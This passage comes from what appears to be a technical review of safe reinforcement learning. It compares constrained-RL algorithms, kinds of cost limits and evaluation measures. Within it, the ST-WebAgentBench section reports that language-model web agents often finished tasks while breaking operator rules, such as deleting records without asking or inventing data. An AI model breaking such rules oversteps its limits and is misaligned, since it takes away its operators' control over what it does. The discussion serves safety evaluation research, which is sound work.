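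None of these columns shows results for an ordinary fixed penalty. The closest method is P3O, which applies a fixed weight to the predicted cost above the limit. In OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks, P3O had returns between −2.1 and 1.6 and still exceeded the limit in every task. These results use only one weight, and another might have worked better.

Belouadah and colleagues report better results from 2026. The figures below are again return and cost, averaged over five seeds, excluding extreme values. The last column shows PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier.

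| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| Point, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Car, buttons | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.9 (33.3) | −1.4 (32.7) |

Belouadah and colleagues did not train an unconstrained agent, but OmniSafe's TRPO can serve as a rough baseline if they used the easier versions of the tasks, as the returns suggest. By this comparison, CSPO earned about 87% of TRPO's return with Point and 74% with Car in the goal tasks, and 33% and 3% in the button tasks. In five running tasks, it earned between 31% and 83%.

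A low share doesn't always mean that an algorithm did badly, because a speed limit also limits the return that any compliant runner can earn. For the ant, most of OmniSafe's constrained methods finished between about 2,500 and 3,300, compared with about 6,000 without a constraint, so 3,300 may be close to the best that the speed limit allows. Nobody has published the best safe return for the button tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the loss there is unavoidable.

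### Whether the ranking is stable

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to robot arms, a drone and several legged robots. Some robots had to chase moving targets or defend an area, and some hazards moved towards the robot. All eight algorithms used the same trust-region training and network size, so differences between them should come mainly from how they handle the cost.

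The Lagrangian methods were the safest when results were averaged over groups of similar algorithms. CPO and its relative PCPO earned nearly as much return as unconstrained methods but became unsafe on complex robots, which Zhao and colleagues say matches the Safety Gym results. Methods that correct each action before the robot carries it out were reliable only on simple robots.

The ranking of the methods changed with the type of robot. On the arms, the Lagrangian methods did poorly on reward, while the methods that correct actions did well on both reward and safety. PCPO was much safer than CPO on the drone but often slightly less safe on the other robots.

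Zhao and colleagues set the limit at zero, and CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods still struggled to eliminate violations. The zero limit also affects the ranking. Because the cost is never below the limit, an ordinary multiplier can rise but never fall, which pushes Lagrangian methods towards caution throughout training. This may partly explain why they were safer and earned less reward.

The same algorithm can perform very differently in two studies. PPO-Lagrangian earned rewards of 13.0 with Point and 13.3 with Car in OmniSafe's easier goal tasks, but 21.8 and 27.7 in the experiments by Belouadah and colleagues. Both studies used the OmniSafe library, 10 million training steps, and a safety limit of 25. These differences are larger than most gaps between algorithms in either study.

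Hazra and colleagues also adapted their comparison methods from OmniSafe, and reported that FOCOPS and PCPO struggled to find a policy within the limit for the ant and the half-cheetah. In OmniSafe's own results, both methods met the limit on both robots, with costs between 2.4 and 19.1. The conflicting results seem more likely to come from differences in settings, or in how the researchers measured the final policy, than from the algorithms themselves.

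The order can also reverse from one task to another. In the 2026 comparison, PPO with PID control earned 2,798 on the half-cheetah and CSPO earned 2,008, and both stayed within the limit. On the goal task with the Point robot, PPO with PID control earned about a quarter as much as CSPO.

Some of the claimed improvements are also small compared with the variation between seeds. With Point in the goal task, CSPO earned 23.8 ± 0.8 and APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian method, earned 23.1 ± 0.4, so their 95% intervals overlap. With Car, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than CSPO, but Belouadah and colleagues rank it lower because its cost, 26.8 ± 2.0, exceeded the limit. Another set of seeds could have put the cost within the limit.

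The broad patterns are more reliable than any exact ranking. Constrained methods have far lower costs than unconstrained agents, button tasks with Car remain nearly unsolved, and CPO tends to end navigation tasks with costs slightly above the limit. OmniSafe and the 2026 comparison don't include Doggo, so they don't show whether newer methods can make it walk safely.

### Violations during training

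A robot that learns in the real world can do harm long before training ends. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to be able to stop training at any moment and have a safe policy. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, solves a small constrained problem at each update, as CPO does, but lets the update use only part of the gap between the policy's cost and the limit. In one experiment that part was half, so if a policy's cost was 4 below the limit, the next policy's cost had to be at least 2 below it. The steps therefore shrink as the policy approaches the limit.

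The update also allows for the curvature of the cost function, so it would keep every policy safe if the algorithm knew the costs and slopes exactly. The algorithm has to estimate them from episodes, and Mestres and colleagues prove that with enough episodes the next policy is safe with any chosen probability below 1.

The experiments tested the algorithm on a flat map with five obstacles. One agent could move in any direction, and the other was a robot that had to turn before changing course. The table shows the share of policies during training whose estimated average cost was within the limit. The return is negative because the reward falls with distance from the target.

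| Method | Free-moving agent: safe policies | Return | Turning robot: safe policies | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

Over 1,500 updates with the free-moving agent, the Lagrangian method with its multiplier starting at zero produced about 1,100 unsafe policies, while CPO produced about two. Starting the multiplier at 4 removed most but not all of the violations. In Safety Gym, however, CPO's cost rate over all of training was more than twice that of the Lagrangian methods.

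The simpler setting probably explains most of the difference. The free-moving agent's policy had 800 adjustable numbers instead of a large neural network, its cost rose gradually near an obstacle, and it started from a policy that was already safe. CPO's predictions should be much more accurate under those conditions. Mestres and colleagues also report only one step size for the multiplier, and a larger one might have shortened the unsafe period.

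Belouadah and colleagues measured how long CSPO took to get back within the limit after exceeding it. For the ant, this took an average of 3.6 rounds of training where the cost changed slowly with the policy and 5.3 where it changed steeply. A round is 20,000 steps, so even a method designed for quick recovery stayed above the limit for roughly 70,000 to 105,000 steps on average. Their measure of how often violations occur leaves out the first 30% of training, when their multiplier, which starts at 0.001, has had the least time to grow.

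Ray and colleagues doubt that algorithms of this general type can do much better. An agent that learns only from its latest batch of experience and doesn't build a model of its surroundings has to keep causing unsafe events to keep learning about them. They suggest methods that store older experience or build a model instead.

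## Choosing the limit and judging the trained agent

Nearly every robot in the Safety Gym comparisons had the same limit, an average cost of 25 per episode. CPO and the Lagrangian methods both constrain this average, so they treat two agents with the same average cost alike, even if one spreads its cost over many episodes and the other incurs all of it in a few.

### What each kind of limit permits

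Suppose the cost now measures severity, with 1 for passing too close to someone and 100 for knocking someone down. One warehouse robot passes too close to one person in every episode. Another keeps its distance unless a pallet blocks an aisle, which happens in one episode out of 50. It then reverses without looking, and half the time it knocks someone down.

| | Frequent close passes | Rare collisions |
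|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with a violation | 100% | 1% |
| Episodes with a cost above 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Expected cost once a pallet blocks an aisle | 1 | 50 |

A limit of 1 on the average cost accepts both robots. A limit on the violation rate favours the one that knocks people down.

Ray and colleagues list several stricter alternatives. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget. If at most 5% of episodes may cost more than 10, the second robot still passes, and it would pass even if a collision cost 10,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, so it reflects severity. The second robot fails a limit of 5 on the average of its worst 5% of episodes. The designer has to choose the share carefully, because the average over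 the robot's worst 50% is only 2, which is under the same limit.

*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) limits the expected future cost from every state that the policy can reach, so a rare situation such as the blocked aisle gets the same protection as a common one. The paper's example is a narrow corridor where two cars must negotiate who goes first. A rule that bans risky places would keep a car out of the corridor, but a limit on future cost lets it enter if it can get through safely.

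Zhou and colleagues assign a violation a cost of 1. Taken literally, a limit below 1 then comes close to a ban on violations, because the policy is not allowed to reach a state where one occurs. Their algorithm relaxes the limit by weighting each state by how often the policy visits it, but it also gives safety more weight where the predicted risk is high. They report 33% fewer collisions for a four-legged robot among moving obstacles and at least 50% fewer violations in a driving simulator.

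The strictest limit allows no violations at all. It rejects both warehouse robots, and perhaps every robot that moves near people.

A limit on the average suits harms that add up, such as wear or noise, because ten small amounts are about as bad as one that is ten times larger. For injuries, a limit on the worst episodes or on every state is more appropriate. However, a stricter limit is no use if training fails to meet it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, tested an algorithm that limits the average of the worst half of outcomes. On a task where a robot circles inside a narrow strip, the algorithm finished with an average cost of 92.7 against a limit of 25.

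### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Suppose a robot may incur a total cost of at most 25 in any episode. It should behave differently after accumulating 24 than after accumulating 3, even if everything around it looks the same. An ordinary policy can't do this, because its input doesn't include past costs. State augmentation adds the remaining budget to the input. This budget starts at 25 and drops with every cost.

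Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, combine this with a limit on the excess. If C is an episode's total cost and b the budget, their algorithm, UCP, aims for

E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0,

where E is the average over episodes. Costs below the budget count as zero, so a cheap episode can't make up for an expensive one. UCP therefore has to predict the whole range of possible costs. A certain cost of 20 never exceeds a budget of 25, but an even chance of 0 or 40 has the same average and exceeds the budget by 7.5 on average.

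Like other Lagrangian methods, UCP adjusts a multiplier, but its multiplier depends on the budget. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so a single policy learns to handle any budget in that range. The table shows results for the Car robot on the easier goal task with a budget of 25, from five training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
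|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP with a limit on the average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| UCP trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Limit on the average cost, budget not in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

The agent in the second row meets the usual limit of 25, yet it goes over budget in more than a third of its episodes. Its excess, averaged over all episodes, is about 7.6, compared with 0.6 for UCP, whose reward is only 2% lower. Both versions that limit the average cost often exceed the budget, even the one that observes how much of it remains, so the improvement comes mainly from limiting the excess.

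In theory, UCP's limit allows no excess. UCP still exceeds the budget in 9.4% of episodes, because the algorithm tolerates a small average excess and its predictions are imperfect. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantees for UCP.

A policy that accepts different budgets also helps the designer choose one, because the designer can run it at several budgets and see how much each increase raises the return. In most of the running tasks, a larger budget barely raised the return, so a strict budget sacrifices little there. In a harder goal task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the car separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With all three budgets at zero, the car's return was −0.33 and it still incurred a total cost of 4.3. With each budget at 15, its return was 14.15 and its total cost was 12.45.

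### Blocking actions

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, consider the strictest limit, which requires violations to have zero probability. They show that this is equivalent to a fixed penalty as its weight λ grows without bound. Their algorithm goes further and removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices.

For every action in every state, the algorithm keeps a label that starts at 0, meaning no known danger. If the action causes damage, its label becomes −∞ and the agent can never choose that action there again. If every action in a state is labelled −∞, any action that led to that state gets the same label. Over many episodes, the −∞ labels spread backwards from the damage, and the agent learns to turn back several steps before it.

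Castellano and colleagues tested this in a small maze where bumping into a wall counted as a violation. They trained 1,000 agents with blocking and 1,000 ordinary agents with an infinite penalty for hitting a wall. Both groups took about the same time to learn to reach the goal. Violations levelled off with blocking but kept accumulating with the penalty, because those agents explored by choosing a random action about a tenth of the time, including actions they had already learned were dangerous. Even an infinite penalty therefore doesn't prevent violations if the agent explores without taking it into account.

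The agents with blocking still had to hit a wall to learn it was there, which is unacceptable if the first violation can kill someone. The method also needs a separate label for each state, so it doesn't directly suit a robot with a camera, which rarely sees exactly the same image twice. One false alarm blocks an action permanently. Since any chance of damage is enough to block an action, a robot among unpredictable people might end up with no permitted actions.

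A planner that can predict what an action will do can block a dangerous one before the agent ever tries it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) uses a planner that looks several steps ahead and requires the probability of leaving the safe area to stay below ε at each step. Like the drones' safety filter, the planner replaces any proposed action that fails this test.

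The agent samples its next action from a normal distribution, and the planner calculates the probability of leaving the safe area from how far this randomness spreads the predicted positions. The planner divides ε equally among the boundaries of the safe area and keeps a margin from each. With four boundaries and ε = 1%, the predicted position must stay at least 2.8 standard deviations inside each boundary. Reducing ε to 0.01% increases the margin only to about 4.1 standard deviations.

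Even so, with ε = 0.1%, the guarantee allows an average of up to 1,000 unsafe states in a million steps. Pfrommer and colleagues avoided this by giving the planner a slightly smaller safe area than the real one, and report no violations in a million training steps with a simulated quadrotor. But their planner had an exact model of how the quadrotor would respond to each command, and no warehouse planner has such a model of the people on the floor.

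### What each measure hides

Once training has finished, the choice of measure can make the same agent look safe or dangerous.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Violations per episode | How severe they were and how much work the agent did |
| Violations per unit of work | A rise in total harm when the agent does more work |
| Share of successes with a violation | Violations in failed episodes |
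| Cost rate over training | When the costs occurred and how safe the final policy is |
| Longest run of unsafe steps | How often shorter violations occur |
| Safe completion | Whether the remaining episodes were harmless failures or accidents |

If a robot succeeds in 50 of 100 episodes and violates the safety constraint in 5 of those successful episodes, 10% of its successes involve a violation. It may also have violated the constraint in 40 of the 50 failures, which would make the overall violation rate 45%.

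Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate because it counts every unsafe event in training, including those that occur while the agent is within its limit. They point out that a dangerous start can raise the average less when the run is longer. A robot with 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million has a cost rate of 10%. If it trains for another nine million steps with no unsafe ones, the rate falls to 1%, although the harm is the same. A run whose cost swings between 0 and 50 can also have the same rate as one that stays at 25.

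Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. They illustrate this with two paths that have similar total costs. One repeatedly touches the edge of a forbidden area but never stays inside for more than 3 steps, while the other stays inside for 8 in a row. They divide the longest run in each episode by the episode's length and take the highest value in each batch. Then, for each third of training, they average the worst tenth of these batch values.

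On one task, CPO and the algorithm that restricts the worst half of outcomes both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's longest runs took up 20% of an episode, and the other algorithm's took up 50%. CPO's training was safer by this measure, but its final policy had an average cost of 8.3 against a limit of 5, while the other's final policy had a cost close to zero. Which algorithm is safer depends on whether training or the finished policy can hurt someone.

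The longest run can also be misleading when it is short. On the same task, a Lagrangian method scored 19% in the last third because its agent had learned to take the quickest route straight through the forbidden area, breaking the limit in essentially the same way every time.

Average cost per episode can be just as misleading when episodes vary in length. Eckel and colleagues found that, early in the training of a one-legged hopping robot, one method had a lower cost per episode than another partly because its episodes ended sooner. Its longest unsafe stretches took up 85% of each episode, compared with 76% for the other method.

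The safe completion rate combines success and safety, but it needs to be reported with the violation rate because it doesn't distinguish safe failures from unsafe trips. If a robot delivers 60 of 100 parcels safely and on time, its safe completion rate is 60% whether the other 40 trips are safe but late or injure someone every time.

### Completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) applies safe completion to language-model agents that work in a web browser. Here a "policy" is a written rule for the agent, such as asking before it deletes a record or not inventing missing data. The benchmark has 375 tasks in software for programming projects, online shops and customer records, and these tasks include 3,057 applications of such rules. An agent gets credit for completion under policy only if it finishes the task and breaks none of the rules that apply.

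| Agent | Completion | Completion under policy | Completed tasks that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |

The last column is derived from the two before it. WebVoyager has the smallest gap, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply. An agent's gap could therefore widen as it became more capable, even if it were no less careful.

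All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents break rules. They also make the agents look more reliable than they were, because each agent had three attempts at a task and needed only one success. Each agent completed between 2% and 5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts.

Completion under policy was 18.2% for tasks with one rule and 7.1% for those with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents lack a robust way of handling several rules at once. But much of the drop would occur even if each extra rule were no harder to follow than the first. Agents completed about 24% of tasks, so they kept the rule in roughly 75% of the one-rule tasks they completed. If they kept each of five rules independently at that rate, they would keep all five in 24% of completed tasks,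 compared with an observed share of about 29%.

### How many clean episodes are enough

A test without violations doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. If an agent violates with probability p in each episode, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

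| Clean episodes | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Shen's penalised agent had no violations in 48 attempts at the reporting task, which is compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 6%. If the rate were higher, 48 attempts without a violation would occur less than 5% of the time. By the same standard, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no violations to show that the rate is below 0.1%, or roughly 4,700 if there is one violation.

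These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the check catches every violation. If 48 attempts consist of two at each of 24 tasks, and both attempts at a task always turn out the same, they count as only 24 and the bound rises to 11.7%. If the check misses one violation in five, it takes about 3,700 attempts with no detected violation, instead of 3,000, to show a rate below 0.1%.

The warehouse robot that knocks someone down in 1% of episodes has a 62% chance of completing a 48-episode test without knocking anyone down. The robot with frequent close passes would commit 48 violations in the same test, so the results would probably make the more dangerous robot look perfectly safe.

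A rise in violations is also hard to detect when they are rare. Suppose training raises the violation rate from 1% to 2%. A tester needs about 2,300 episodes each from the old and new policies to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Testers can reduce these numbers by starting episodes in dangerous situations. If every test begins with a blocked aisle, the second robot knocks someone down half the time, and ten tests will almost certainly reveal the problem. This only works if the testers think to test a blocked aisle. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid sampling inside their planner because checking a small probability that way would take too many samples. They calculate the probability from the model instead, so the result is only as reliable as the model.

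### Whether a constraint only moves the problem

Every limit and measure above depends on the cost function, so all of them are open to the objection that a constraint only moves the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function.

Good evidence supports part of this criticism. In the text adventures, a poor detector of immoral actions left the agent with a much higher immorality score, and the AppWorld tests accepted duplicate payment requests because nobody had thought to count them. ST-WebAgentBench checks whether an agent asked for permission by comparing its message with a required text, so an agent that asks properly in different words may count as breaking the rule.

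The criticism is a reason to check some episodes by other means, whichever method trained the agent. It does not favor a fixed penalty over a constraint, because both need the same cost function.

Ray and colleagues conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do. They argue that dividing instructions into things to do and things to avoid gives a learning algorithm useful structure, but they report no experiment testing the conjecture.

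ST-WebAgentBench supports the conjecture as it applies to writing rules. Levy and colleagues produced all 3,057 rule applications from ten templates, whereas each task has its own success checks. A rule about asking for confirmation works for almost any form. Rules about forbidden pages, hidden malicious instructions and error messages were harder to reuse because they depend on what a particular page shows, so they needed custom work for each task.

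Reusing a rule doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it in a new task. In experiments by Shen and by Slutzky and colleagues, safe behaviour transferred less well than skill. Ray and colleagues propose a direct test: train an agent under a limit, change the task but not the safety requirements, and see whether the agent stays within the limit while it learns the new task. Until someone runs this test on a range of tasks, the evidence favours their conjecture for written rules but not for learned behaviour.

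### Reading a report of rising success

1. Find out what the agent was maximising. If the reward included no penalty, the run says nothing about whether penalties work. If it had a fixed penalty, note the weight λ, and if it had a constraint, note the limit and what it applies to.
2. Check how the cost counts violations, whether by step, event or episode, and which harms it leaves out.
3. Compare the violation rates of the first and last policies on the same tasks, with the same checks. A rise in penalised reward can't replace this comparison.
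4. If return and cost both rose under a fixed penalty, divide the increase in return by the increase in cost. For the warehouse shortcut this gives 0.8. If λ is lower than the result, the penalty was too small to deter the change. If it is higher, look for another cause, such as noisy training.
5. Divide violations by the amount of work, then look at the total as well, since people experience the total.
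6. Read the worst episodes individually, along with a random sample of those that the checks marked as clean.
7. Count the test episodes. If none had a violation, divide 3 by their number to get the highest rate that the test can't rule out, and compare it with the rate that would be acceptable in use.
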